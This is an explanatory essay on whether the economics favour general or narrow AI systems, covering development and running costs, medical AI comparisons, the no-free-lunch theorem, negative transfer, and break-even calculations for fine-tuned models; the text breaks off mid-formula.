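# General or narrow AI: which the economics favours, and what the good-enough plateau did to past technology forecasts

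## What does it mean for general AI to be economically favoured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ greatly in how many jobs they can do. A transcription program only turns speech into text, while chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will attempt almost anything a user can type. To call general AI economically favoured is to claim that developers and buyers will find it cheaper and better to rely on systems of wide ability than on many single-purpose ones. The claim matters for forecasting because, without it, it is hard to picture one AI system doing most of the world's intellectual work. An older argument about technology is also relevant to the claim. It holds that some confident forecasts, such as routine supersonic travel, may have failed because customers stopped paying for improvement once the existing product served them well enough.

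Hospitals in 2026 can already choose between giving their doctors a co-pilot that runs on a general language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) and steering them to OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians that draws on the medical literature. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that many hospitals are rolling out the general co-pilots, while OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of physicians use its product. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion. Published tests have reached conflicting results. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that the general models did better. *Expert Evaluation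 of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found OpenEvidence ahead, though OpenEvidence supplied the main set of questions and ran the surveys.

### The cost test

*Does generality pay?* (Eevee, 2020), a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the question testable by comparing two ways to provide the same services at the same levels of competence. Developers can build a suite of narrow systems, one for each service, or a single general system that performs them all. Eevee expected that society would probably adopt whichever costs less to develop and use.

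The comparison fits on one line. Let a general system cost G to develop and gᵢ for each request of type i. Let the narrow system for task i cost Nᵢ to develop and nᵢ per request, and let users make vᵢ requests of that type. The general system wins if

G + Σ gᵢvᵢ < Σ (Nᵢ + nᵢvᵢ)

The left side includes one development cost, probably a very large one, while the right side includes many smaller ones. As the number of requests grows, the cost per request matters more relative to the development costs.

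The test assumes equal competence, but real systems are seldom equal, so a buyer usually has to weigh quality against price. Convenience also matters. Eevee's example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced a few weeks earlier. GPT-3 took instructions in ordinary English and would attempt tasks for which nobody had trained a narrow system. To use a dedicated translation service, by contrast, a programmer has to learn that service's commands. Eevee thought buyers might therefore prefer GPT-3 even if it cost slightly more. The answer also depends on which tasks are included. Eevee had in mind a representative set of language tasks, but the tasks a hospital needs are very different from an airline's.

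The test adds up costs for society as a whole, but a hospital pays a subscription price rather than G. That price recovers a small part of G from each of many customers, so a general system that no hospital could sensibly build for itself may still be the cheapest option for a hospital to buy.

### Where the costs arise

Most general systems begin as a base model, or foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The initial training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models.

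Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller set of examples from one task or field, such as radiological images. It takes much less computing than the original training, though often a lot of human labour, and saves a developer the expense of building a specialised model from scratch. Distillation also reuses an expensive model. Developers train a smaller "student" model to reproduce the answers of a large "teacher" model. The student gains part of the teacher's ability and costs less to run.

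Running cost, or inference cost, is the cost of getting an answer from a trained model, and it recurs with every request. Larger models generally cost more to run. So do reasoning systems, because they use extra computing to work through intermediate steps before they answer.

A router is software that sends each request to the most suitable of several models, so that an easy question goes to a cheap model and a hard one to an expensive model. Rodman does this by hand. To a user, a set of specialist models behind a good router can look exactly like one general system, which is one reason to use the terms "general" and "narrow" carefully.

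### Drawing the line between general and narrow

A general AI system is one that external users can set to a large, open-ended range of tasks. A narrow or specialised system is one that developers have built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The emphasis on external users comes from *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025). El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if external users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks, though they concede that this definition is not fully rigorous.

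It is hard to say how general an AI is because it is hard to define a single task. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could count as social media, translation or simply predicting the next fragment of text. If it counts as social media, the model looks very general, but so does the encryption software that the platform runs. If it counts as text prediction, even a chatbot that can discuss anything has only one use. They also consider weighting each use by the money it brings in, but this also gives an odd result, because Aladdin, BlackRock's investment management software, would then rank as more general than any language model.

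Experts disagree about particular systems for the same reason. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) treats AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, as the archetypal specialist. Bengio and colleagues list its successor, AlphaFold 3, among general-purpose systems because researchers can adapt such models to related work, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped ones. AlphaFold 3 is narrow when measured by what outsiders can request, since it answers one family of questions, about the shapes of biological molecules.

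Lawmakers have also had to distinguish general from narrow AI. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* describes a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks", but it does not specify how wide that range must be. Under the European Commission's later *General FAQ*, a model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission adds that this is not an absolute rule, since a model may lack generality despite exceeding the threshold or be quite general despite falling below it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as fields in which a model can pass the threshold and still count as specialised.

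OpenEvidence is hard to classify as simply general or narrow. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care*, a review of tools for spine doctors, uses three groups: general-purpose systems, specialised decision-support systems, and models for one imaging or prediction task. OpenEvidence belongs in the second group. It is narrower than a chatbot that also drafts contracts, but broader than a program that only reads scans. The questions that Feng and colleagues took from its users came from 30 medical specialties. Because narrowness is a matter of degree, a claim that narrow systems are cheaper means little unless it specifies which broader systems they are being compared with.

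### Doing a task and learning to do it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, but the term has no agreed definition. Goldfeder and colleagues classify the competing definitions along two axes. The first is whether a system can do tasks out of the box or can learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Well-known definitions differ widely in where they fall among the eight resulting combinations.

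- The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every environment that a computer could simulate. That is doing, with the scope set at anything.
- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, speaks of a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. That is doing, within the human range.
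- OpenAI's definition asks for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is doing again, limited to human tasks that matter.
- François Chollet, another AI researcher, looks at how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and so at learning.

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim at a system that can learn to do anything important, whether or not humans can do it. They call this Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence and propose to measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks.

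The result of the cost test depends on which definition in this grid is used. Nobody pays for a system that can do literally anything, so the widest scope has no economic case. If a definition requires doing, the developer has to pay in advance for competence at every task on the list, including tasks that hardly anyone will request. Under a definition that requires only learning, much of the expense comes later, when a task arises, and the learning may well produce a narrow system. A very general learner could therefore exist while specialist systems do nearly all daily work. Speed of learning is close to an economic measure here, since slower adaptation takes more time, data and computing.

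### Size, training and packaging

A model's size does not determine how general it is, though people often treat small models as narrow. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a system that only recommends content may contain trillions of parameters, the numbers set during training. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's openly available Gemma models, is small but not narrow. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the small MedGemma 4B and the most expensive model in the comparison. On tests of general ability, MedGemma scored only slightly below ordinary Gemma models of the same size. It is tuned for medicine but still fairly broad, so a hospital that moves to a smaller model to save money has not necessarily moved to a narrow one.

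A model trained broadly may still be used narrowly. A developer could take a base model that has learned from much of the public internet, fine-tune it on X-rays, and sell it to hospitals only for finding fractures. There is a good deal of evidence that broad training is worthwhile, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that people will end up using broad systems.

Confusing a general model with a product built on it does the most to muddle the medical comparisons. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT, as Bengio and colleagues explain, is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software. A company can build such a system for one profession. One example is Doctorina, a clinical product that *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares with physicians. It consists of agents with different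 functions and a routing component that passes work among them. The doctor agent runs on OpenAI's o3, the agents for final recommendations and for attachments on GPT-5, those for translation and follow-up on the smaller GPT-5 mini, and the one for references on o3-mini. These are all general models, and Doctorina is a medical product because of the system built around them.

Building a specialised product around a general model may improve its results considerably. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on a test of clinical work when it ran alone and 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a workspace that OpenAI offers free to verified medical professionals in the United States. OpenAI created both the test and the product, and The Decoder cautions that the test's design may explain part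 of the gap. Even a much smaller gap would make it hard to treat a comparison between a chatbot and a clinical tool as one between general and specialised AI, because both could be running the same model. Outsiders often cannot check whether they are, and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that neither OpenEvidence nor its rival UpToDate Expert AI has a publicly known base model.

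In the European Commission's reading, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Hardly any fine-tuning comes near that threshold, so regulators in effect treat most specialised products of this kind as a general model with something added. It makes sense to count them the same way in the cost test, as general in development but narrow in use.

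### How good is good enough?

The cost test compares systems at a given level of competence, and in a market that level depends on what buyers will pay for. If a cheap tool reliably returns the right drug dose, a frontier model that could also prove theorems gives the doctor nothing extra on that task, though Rodman still wants the stronger model for tricky cases. The historical argument applies the same reasoning to whole technologies. Engineers could build a supersonic airliner, but most passengers kept buying tickets for slower planes. If they did so because the slower planes were good enough, AI performance could likewise level off at a good-enough plateau, where users won't pay for more even though more is technically possible. The most general and most expensive system might then never be worth building, or might be built but go unused for most of the work people bring to AI. But this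 argument counts against generality only to the extent that breadth costs extra, so a broad, cheap model of middling ability could do very well on such a plateau.

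## Why might narrow systems do better than general ones?

Advocates of specialisation think that a system that takes on a second job nearly always gets worse, slower or more expensive at its first. The fullest recent case for this view comes from Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years. It draws on evolutionary biology, a mathematical theorem and practical experience with neural networks, the trainable models behind most current AI. Older writers reached much the same conclusion from the division of labour in human economies.

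### Finite capacity

A developer has limited computing for training, and a model has limited parameters for storing what it learns, so training on unrelated tasks leaves less of both for the task that matters. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that, if better performance on a task is possible, a system that concentrates on it will typically gain more than one that must also handle other tasks. For example, they expect a machine that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse at proteins than a protein specialist, unless it contains something like that specialist. They also cite ecologists, who find that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the best combination for any one of them.

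In *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, the author would bet on 1,000 different narrow networks against one general system, given equal data, computing and memory, and a real business or military objective. The author expects the general system to need longer training, more checks on its behaviour and more time for each answer.

The bet looks good if the 1,000 tasks have little in common, as proteins and laundry do. But reading contracts and reading medical notes both require English, and 1,000 networks, each with a thousandth of the computing, would have to learn it separately. Narrow training is also harder when data is scarce. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, commented on Eevee's post that if there were a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, the best way to build a sonnet-writing system would probably be to train it only on those.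 There are far too few, so it helps to train on English at large first and then fine-tune on Shakespeare. Another commenter pointed out that translation into languages with little written text improves when the model also trains on other languages. Garfinkel added that his argument is consistent with broad training followed by narrow use.

Even unrelated data can help, in a limited sense. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who favour specialisation themselves, take this objection from a statistical result called Stein's paradox. Suppose a statistician has one noisy measurement xᵢ of each of p quantities, with the same noise (a variance of 1) in each. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. If p is at least three, however, the following rule has a lower total squared error on average, whatever the true values are:

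estimateᵢ = (1 − (p − 2) / Σxⱼ²) xᵢ

The sum includes every measurement, so each estimate depends on all of them, even if the quantities are as unrelated as rainfall, a wage and the weight of a fish. For example, if the measurements are 1, 2 and 2, their squares add up to 9, so the rule multiplies each measurement by 8/9.

This guarantee covers only the total error. The error on a particular quantity may rise, so the guarantee doesn't help a buyer who cares only about that quantity. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the result ignores the cost of computing, which may be much higher for a system that learns from everything. They also object that it assumes all the data are safe to learn from, whereas pooling makes it easier for someone to plant false examples or work out private facts about individuals. Stein's paradox shows that unrelated data can be useful, but not that a general system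 will beat a specialist at the specialist's own job.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. It concerns algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem by trying candidates one after another. Each candidate has a cost, and the algorithm looks for the lowest. Wolpert and Macready, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, showed that all such algorithms perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible cost functions (all possible ways of assigning costs to candidates). In symbols, for any two algorithms a and b that never try the same candidate twice, and any number of tries m,

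Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Here d is any sequence of m costs that an algorithm might find, and P is the probability of finding it. The sums run over every cost function f that maps a finite set of candidates to a finite set of possible costs.

A small game shows why this holds. Three boxes stand in a row, and each either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player may open two boxes. Opening the first and second finds a prize in six of the eight arrangements, and so does opening the first and third. Now suppose that neighbouring boxes tend to match, so that two arrangements never occur: a prize in only the middle box, and prizes in only the two end boxes. Opening the first and second boxes now succeeds in four of the remaining six arrangements, while opening the two end boxes succeeds in five. The second strategy is better because one of the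 two arrangements in which it would fail never occurs.

According to *A No-Free-Lunch theorem for non-uniform distributions of target functions* (2004), all algorithms tie in average performance over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling a function's values among the candidates always produces another function in the set. The six remaining arrangements of boxes fail this condition, since moving a single prize from an end box to the middle gives an arrangement that never occurs. Any regularity that links a candidate to its neighbours breaks the condition in the same way, and real problems have many such regularities.

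A related theorem by Wolpert shows that every program that learns from examples gets 50% of unseen cases right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems. On that average, a program that picks the rule that fits its training examples worst does as well as one that picks the best-fitting rule. Nobody takes this as a reason to prefer badly fitting rules, because the average includes an enormous number of problems in which the training examples have no bearing on the unseen cases. On those problems, a specialist would do no better than a generalist.

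Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, drew the lesson that an algorithm needs problem-specific knowledge to do better than random search. That is sound, but the knowledge could be as narrow as protein folding or as broad as anything that happens in a world with stable physical laws. Their theorem does not determine how broad the class of problems can be before performance suffers. Goldfeder and colleagues add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This rules out only a system that can do everything, so it does not show that narrow systems would be better for a company with 500 kinds of task.

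Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tried to measure how much structure real problems share. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of data. Random data can rarely be compressed much; at most one in 512 random strings of bits, for example, can be shortened by ten bits or more. The researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets to far smaller sizes than random labels would allow.

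The researchers then took networks designed for images and gave them tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turning each column into a pixel. Although these data were nothing like photographs, the networks learned rules simple enough for the researchers to prove that they would do better than guessing on new cases. Language models were also biased towards simple patterns. GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate, and even language models with random, untrained parameters had the same bias. If real data are mostly simple and neural networks are biased towards simple explanations, one learning method can work in many fields.

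This is a good answer to the theorem, but it supports a claim only about learning methods. A network that does better than guessing on flight delays may still do much worse than the best method designed for tables. A developer could also use the same kind of network for clicks and for delays but train a separate model for each. Goldblum and colleagues point to a historical trend in which a few general architectures have replaced methods that engineers designed by hand for each field. The theorem has little bearing on whether customers will also end up with a few trained models.

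### Conflicting gradients and mixtures of experts

Negative transfer occurs when training a model on some tasks makes it worse at another. It is a stronger argument for specialisation than the theorem because it happens in real systems. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute it to tasks that compete for space in the model or produce conflicting gradients.

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the rate at which the error on a task rises as that parameter rises. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If a model trains on tasks A and B together, with gradients g_A and g_B, it moves against the sum of the two. For a small step of size η, the error on task A changes by approximately

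−η (|g_A|² + g_A · g_B)

The last term is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If it is positive, training on B also helps A. If it is negative but smaller in size than |g_A|², the model still improves at A, but more slowly than it would by training on A alone. If it is negative and larger in size than |g_A|², the step makes the model worse at A.

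Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the error gradient is (1, 0) for task A and (−2, 1) for task B. Decreasing the first parameter reduces the error on A, but increasing it reduces the error on B, and B's gradient is larger in that parameter. The dot product of the gradients is −2 and |g_A|² is 1, so a gradient descent step on the summed errors, with learning rate η, raises the error on A by about η.

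More parameters and more context can remove some of these conflicts, though they add to the running cost. For example, two clients of a translation model may want the same word translated differently. If the input doesn't identify the client, no amount of training will satisfy both, but if it does, a large enough model can learn to give each client the right word. Unrelated tasks also need not conflict much. Two directions picked at random in a space with billions of dimensions are almost certain to be nearly at right angles, so their dot product is small relative to their lengths. Real gradients are not random, however, so only experiments can show whether a particular pair of tasks will help or hurt each other.

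When tasks arrive one after another, the same conflict can appear as catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task erases skill at an old one. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* treated forgetting as one of two main obstacles to a general system that keeps adding skills, but considered it more likely than not that researchers would overcome both within five to ten years. Its case for narrow systems therefore did not depend on general ones being impossible to build.

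Many developers reduce these conflicts with a mixture-of-experts model, in which parts of the network have many alternative versions, called experts. For each fragment of text, a small routing layer scores the experts and activates only one or a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters while using a small fraction of them at any moment. During training, different inputs adjust different experts, so the inputs interfere less with one another.

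Goldfeder and colleagues see the use of this design as an acknowledgment that uniform sharing has limits. They argue that such models are only "seemingly" general and perform best through internal specialisation. Their view has some merit, because a developer who could get the same results with every parameter shared would have less reason to add experts. But the developer trains the experts together as parts of one network, and they usually share other layers. An expert also need not match any job a customer would recognise, since the routing layer learns its own way of dividing the work. The whole model is one general system when judged by what outside users can ask it to do.

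So the design supports specialisation inside a model, but it also helps the case for general products because it lowers the cost of covering many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues partly concede this, allowing that a machine for both proteins and laundry might match the specialists by using internal routing or dedicated submodels. A hospital would still buy that machine as a single product.

### The bitter lesson

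In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Sutton gave the name "the bitter lesson" to a pattern in AI research. Methods that improve with more computing power have tended to outperform methods that depend on human knowledge of a particular domain. The lesson is about general methods, which can produce very narrow systems, although people often cite it in favour of general AI. DeepMind's program AlphaZero used one learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

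Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson and say that it is compatible with specialisation. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. This distinction between domain knowledge and domain focus is a good one, and AlphaZero illustrates it well.

Specialisation works best where a narrow field can supply as much training material as the computers can use. A game-playing program can generate its own by playing against itself. Sonnets and rare diseases offer no such supply, so a developer with a lot of computing power has to look for data elsewhere, which makes the model broader. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend self-supervised learning, in which a model first picks up generic knowledge from unlabelled data, as a promising route to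 fast adaptation. Their specialists would then develop from a fairly general model.

### The division of labour

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for proposing "smart contracts", has argued that the idea of an all-encompassing intelligence conflicts with how the modern economy works. The economy's productivity depends on extreme specialisation, and he sees no reason for machines to be different. He also appeals to computer science's long experience with specialised and general algorithms. For example, a program that can sort anything by comparing items in pairs needs a number of steps that grows roughly as n log n for n items. If the items are all whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can count how many there are of each, and the work grows only as n.

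Garfinkel described a similar argument in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Eevee quotes. He said that it was easier to create separate systems that each play one Atari game well than one system that plays them all well. He suggested that this might reflect a general principle, as cells become more specialised in larger organisms and workers do in more complex economies. He was setting out one side of the question, and in a later comment on Eevee's post he listed several pressures towards general systems.

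The economic argument goes back to Adam Smith's pin factory, where making a pin took eighteen operations. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recall that Smith saw productivity rise with each further division of the work, and that he thought the size of the market limited how far this could go. A town that buys few pins cannot support eighteen pin trades. The same limit should apply to AI, so a task that few people need done may never get a specialist system.

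People have strong reasons to specialise that software lacks. A surgeon may train for fifteen years, can operate on only one patient at a time, and eventually retires. Learning contract law would take time out of a short career, and she could not use both skills at once. A developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, so one copy can review scans while another drafts contracts, and no skill is lost to retirement. Training the model in a second skill still costs money, but the developer pays once for all the copies.

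David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage showed that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this to argue that a less capable agent can still be useful to a more capable one. That is true when the more capable agent has limited time. But when a general system can run in as many copies as customers will pay for, the limit is the price of computing, and a weaker specialist will keep its work only if it is cheaper.

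The usual arguments against specialisation are also weaker for software. Critics of the assembly line complained that repetitive work injured people, bored them and took away their sense of purpose. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that these concerns don't apply to algorithms. A program can repeat a task a billion times without getting worse at it.

Some engineering reasons for specialisation do apply to AI. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it has a single, precisely defined job, experts could study it thoroughly for decades, and programmers now use it almost everywhere. Narrow modules also need fewer permissions. A program that only translates text does not need access to the internet, the user's files or the webcam, so an attacker who takes control of it can do little damage. General models train on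 huge, varied datasets, in which false or private material is harder to find and remove.

These are good reasons to divide software into modules, but they count for less when the task is hard to define. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that translating and drafting emails are extremely hard to specify, so even a narrow translation model cannot get the kind of proof that suits a fingerprint function. A company can also restrict what a general model may access. Modules also have to work together, which Garfinkel compares to three people cooking a meal, who must spend some of their effort deciding who does what and tracking progress. Firms face a similar problem with suppliers, and the economic research that El-Mhamdi and colleagues review suggests that a company has strong incentives to bring a supplier's work in-house when the terms of a deal are hard to write down.

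### Can one design be best at everything?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that every engineering design involves trade-offs and that "you cannot optimize every dimension." He compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many things adequately and none very well. He adds that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can beat any human physical achievement, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything.

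Trade-offs of this kind apply to designs that have reached the limit of what is possible. A modern phone takes better photographs than an early digital camera and is also a better telephone than those sold at the time, because technology has improved. A camera made with today's parts can still take better photographs than the phone. Similarly, a new general model may beat every existing specialist in some field until someone builds a specialist with equally good methods, and whether anyone does depends on how much the extra quality is worth. Kelly's rule may well be true of the best possible systems and still be a poor guide to what people will buy. He offers it as a maxim and doesn't test any AI system against it.

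### Are people general?

Much of the argument assumes that human intelligence is an example of generality, which LeCun denies. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general, but that this is "simply an illusion". His favourite evidence is chess, which he says people are bad at because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player, looks good only in comparison with other humans.

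In December 2025 Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He called a system general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and AI foundation models both come close to this and approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

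LeCun and his co-authors answered in their paper that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. With finite memory, time and attention, a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The number of possible problems is vast. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, or about 10³⁰⁸, to assign a yes or a no to each set. Kelly had made a similar objection years earlier, writing that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory.

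Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "general". The Federal's *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash* quotes a follow-up in which LeCun objected to using the word to mean "human-level". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that other critics of LeCun reply that people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with a calculator.

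Neither LeCun's standard nor Hassabis's helps a buyer much. Almost all of the 10³⁰⁸ ways of assigning answers are patternless, and nobody would pay to have a machine learn them. Hassabis's standard ignores time and memory, which are most of what a buyer pays for. The tasks people want done are many but finite, and for those a system only needs to be about as versatile as a person, whether or not that counts as general. Fast Company reports that LeCun wants AI labs to concentrate on specific, valuable uses and bring them to market, which a lab could do with either a general model or narrow ones.

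### Who operates the specialised tools?

Humans are the best-known example of a versatile mind, and they have competed well against more specialised animals. In an online exchange, a critic asked Szabo why, if specialisation is so efficient, specialised organisms had not taken every niche that humans occupy. The critic suggested that a specialised method may well be better when one exists, but that inventing one is hard, both for engineers and for evolution. A general method can be used in the meantime.

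*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. It argues that general intelligence proved useful only once, when repeated ice ages rewarded fast adaptation, and that narrow minds work better in the rest of nature. Kelly mentions squirrels, which can remember where they left several thousand acorns. Both readings fit the facts, since narrow minds suit most species, but the one very versatile species has taken over much of the land the others lived on. An investor would probably care more about that species' success, though it is only one case and people had help from language, large societies and tools.

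Those tools are mostly specialised, as in Szabo's economy. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, has replied that a general system would replace the person who operates the specialised tools. An airline may have one program for ticket prices, another for crew rosters and another for fuel. Its staff decide which to run, supply the information and notice when a result makes no sense. The success of narrow programs at their own jobs is weak evidence that they could also do the staff's jobs.

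Szabo could fairly answer that airline staff are specialists too, since the person who sets ticket prices does not plan the rosters. But both started with the same broad abilities and learned their jobs later. They can read an unfamiliar report, explain a problem to a colleague and retrain if the airline closes. In that respect they are more like fine-tuned versions of one base model than programs built separately for pricing and rostering.

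A general system might also make the narrow tools itself. *The Anti-Singularity*, a blog post, discusses Jiayi Weng's proposal to have language models write task-specific rules and keep revising them until they work. Its example is a program that GPT-5.4 wrote to play the video game *Doom*. The post leaves open whether this is the future of the field and expresses the hope that it isn't. If it is, cheap narrow programs could do most of the routine work, while a general system did the smaller but harder job of writing them.

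This possibility also weakens two of Garfinkel's reasons for expecting general systems. He thought they would be more efficient when people don't know which tasks will come up, because finding or building a narrow system for each new task takes time and money. He also thought they would avoid the work of coordinating many separate systems. He then gave a likely reply based on comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler's model in which general capability comes from many task-focused services, including the service of making new ones. Under that model, automated research might become so good at producing and coordinating narrow systems that both problems would shrink. Garfinkel was unsure whether that would hold in the long run.

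## When does one general system cost less than many narrow ones?

The cost of developing one general AI system can be spread over many tasks, but a narrow system is usually cheaper to run. Which saving is larger depends on how many tasks there are, how often each one comes up, what a mistake costs and how fast general models are getting cheaper.

### Sharing the cost of development

Suppose a developer wants AI to do k different tasks. It could build a separate system for each, at a cost of S per task. Or it could train one base model for G and then adapt that model to each task for a further a. The shared route is cheaper when

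G + ka < kS

which is the same as

k > G / (S − a)

Adapting a general model instead of building a narrow system from scratch saves S − a on each task. The general model costs less overall only if these savings add up to more than the price of the base model, which they cannot do if adapting it costs as much as starting from scratch.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, gives an extreme hypothetical example in which automating any one task from scratch, whether translating, driving or stacking boxes, would cost a company $1 trillion. The company could instead build a general base model for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for $1 billion. The two approaches would cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks, separate systems would cost $10 trillion and the adapted general model $1.009 trillion.

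Barnett was mostly interested in what this implies about timing. If automating each task took its own trillion dollars, companies would start with the most profitable tasks and reach the rest much later. If the tasks can share nearly all of the cost, companies automate very little until the base model exists, and then many tasks become affordable to automate at about the same time. He raised this against Drexler's account of comprehensive AI services, because he thought Drexler had overlooked base models.

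The result depends heavily on the cost of adaptation. With the same base model but an adaptation cost of $900 billion, sharing would pay only from the tenth task onward. Real tasks also differ in S. A program that reads postcodes needs only a small model, so its developer has no reason to help pay for a huge one. Barnett similarly argues that training a separate model for each task could make sense when budgets were tiny, as they mostly were in 2018, but is extremely wasteful if adequate performance takes 10²⁵ operations.

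Most companies, like the hospital that pays a subscription, do not pay G directly. They compare S with the cost of adapting a general model plus the owner's fee. That comparison makes a stand-alone model such as BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained for finance, hard to justify on cost alone.

All of this concerns training. Barnett expected many of the adapted models to do a single job each, because general models cost more to run. He thought a chief executive's work might need very broad ability, but that a developer could compress a translation model a great deal before its translations became unacceptable.

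### When a specialised model pays for itself

A company that already uses a general model can replace it on one task by paying the adaptation cost a once. If the general model costs g per request and the specialised one costs n, the company saves g − n each time. The number of requests it needs to recover its money is the break-even volume:

break-even volume = a / (g − n)

An insurer might use a general model to sort incoming claims, at 1 cent per request. It could spend $50,000 to fine-tune a small model that does the job for 0.1 cents. (All figures for this insurer, here and below, are invented.) The small model would save 0.9 cents per request, so the insurer would break even after about 5.6 million requests. That would take nine months at 20,000 claims a day, or 30 years at 500 a day.

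The smaller insurer does even worse if it has to host the specialised model itself. The provider of a general model can keep its machines busy with requests from thousands of customers, whereas an insurer pays for its own machine even when it is idle overnight. If keeping the specialised model available costs an extra $2,000 a month, the savings on the first 220,000 requests each month only cover that cost.

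For rare tasks the calculation is hardly worth doing. If a task comes up 1,000 times a year, the general model does it for $10 in total, so a specialised system could save at most $10 a year.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that running costs already matter more than training costs. They say most of the energy use has moved from one-time training to answering requests, and that reasoning models have increased the computing per query by orders of magnitude. They propose "societies" of small expert models, each with deep knowledge of one domain. A light general model would split up a user's question and send the parts to the right experts. Belova and colleagues expect each query to use far less energy because only those experts would run.

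A large total volume of requests is a good reason to look for savings on each one, but it doesn't guarantee a large volume for each specialist model. A billion requests spread evenly over a million tasks give each task only 1,000. A general model with a mixture-of-experts design can also achieve some of the same savings.

### The cost of being wrong

So far the two models have been equally good at sorting claims. Suppose instead that the specialised model makes a mistake on an extra fraction e of requests, and that each mistake costs L. The break-even volume becomes

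a / (g − n − eL)

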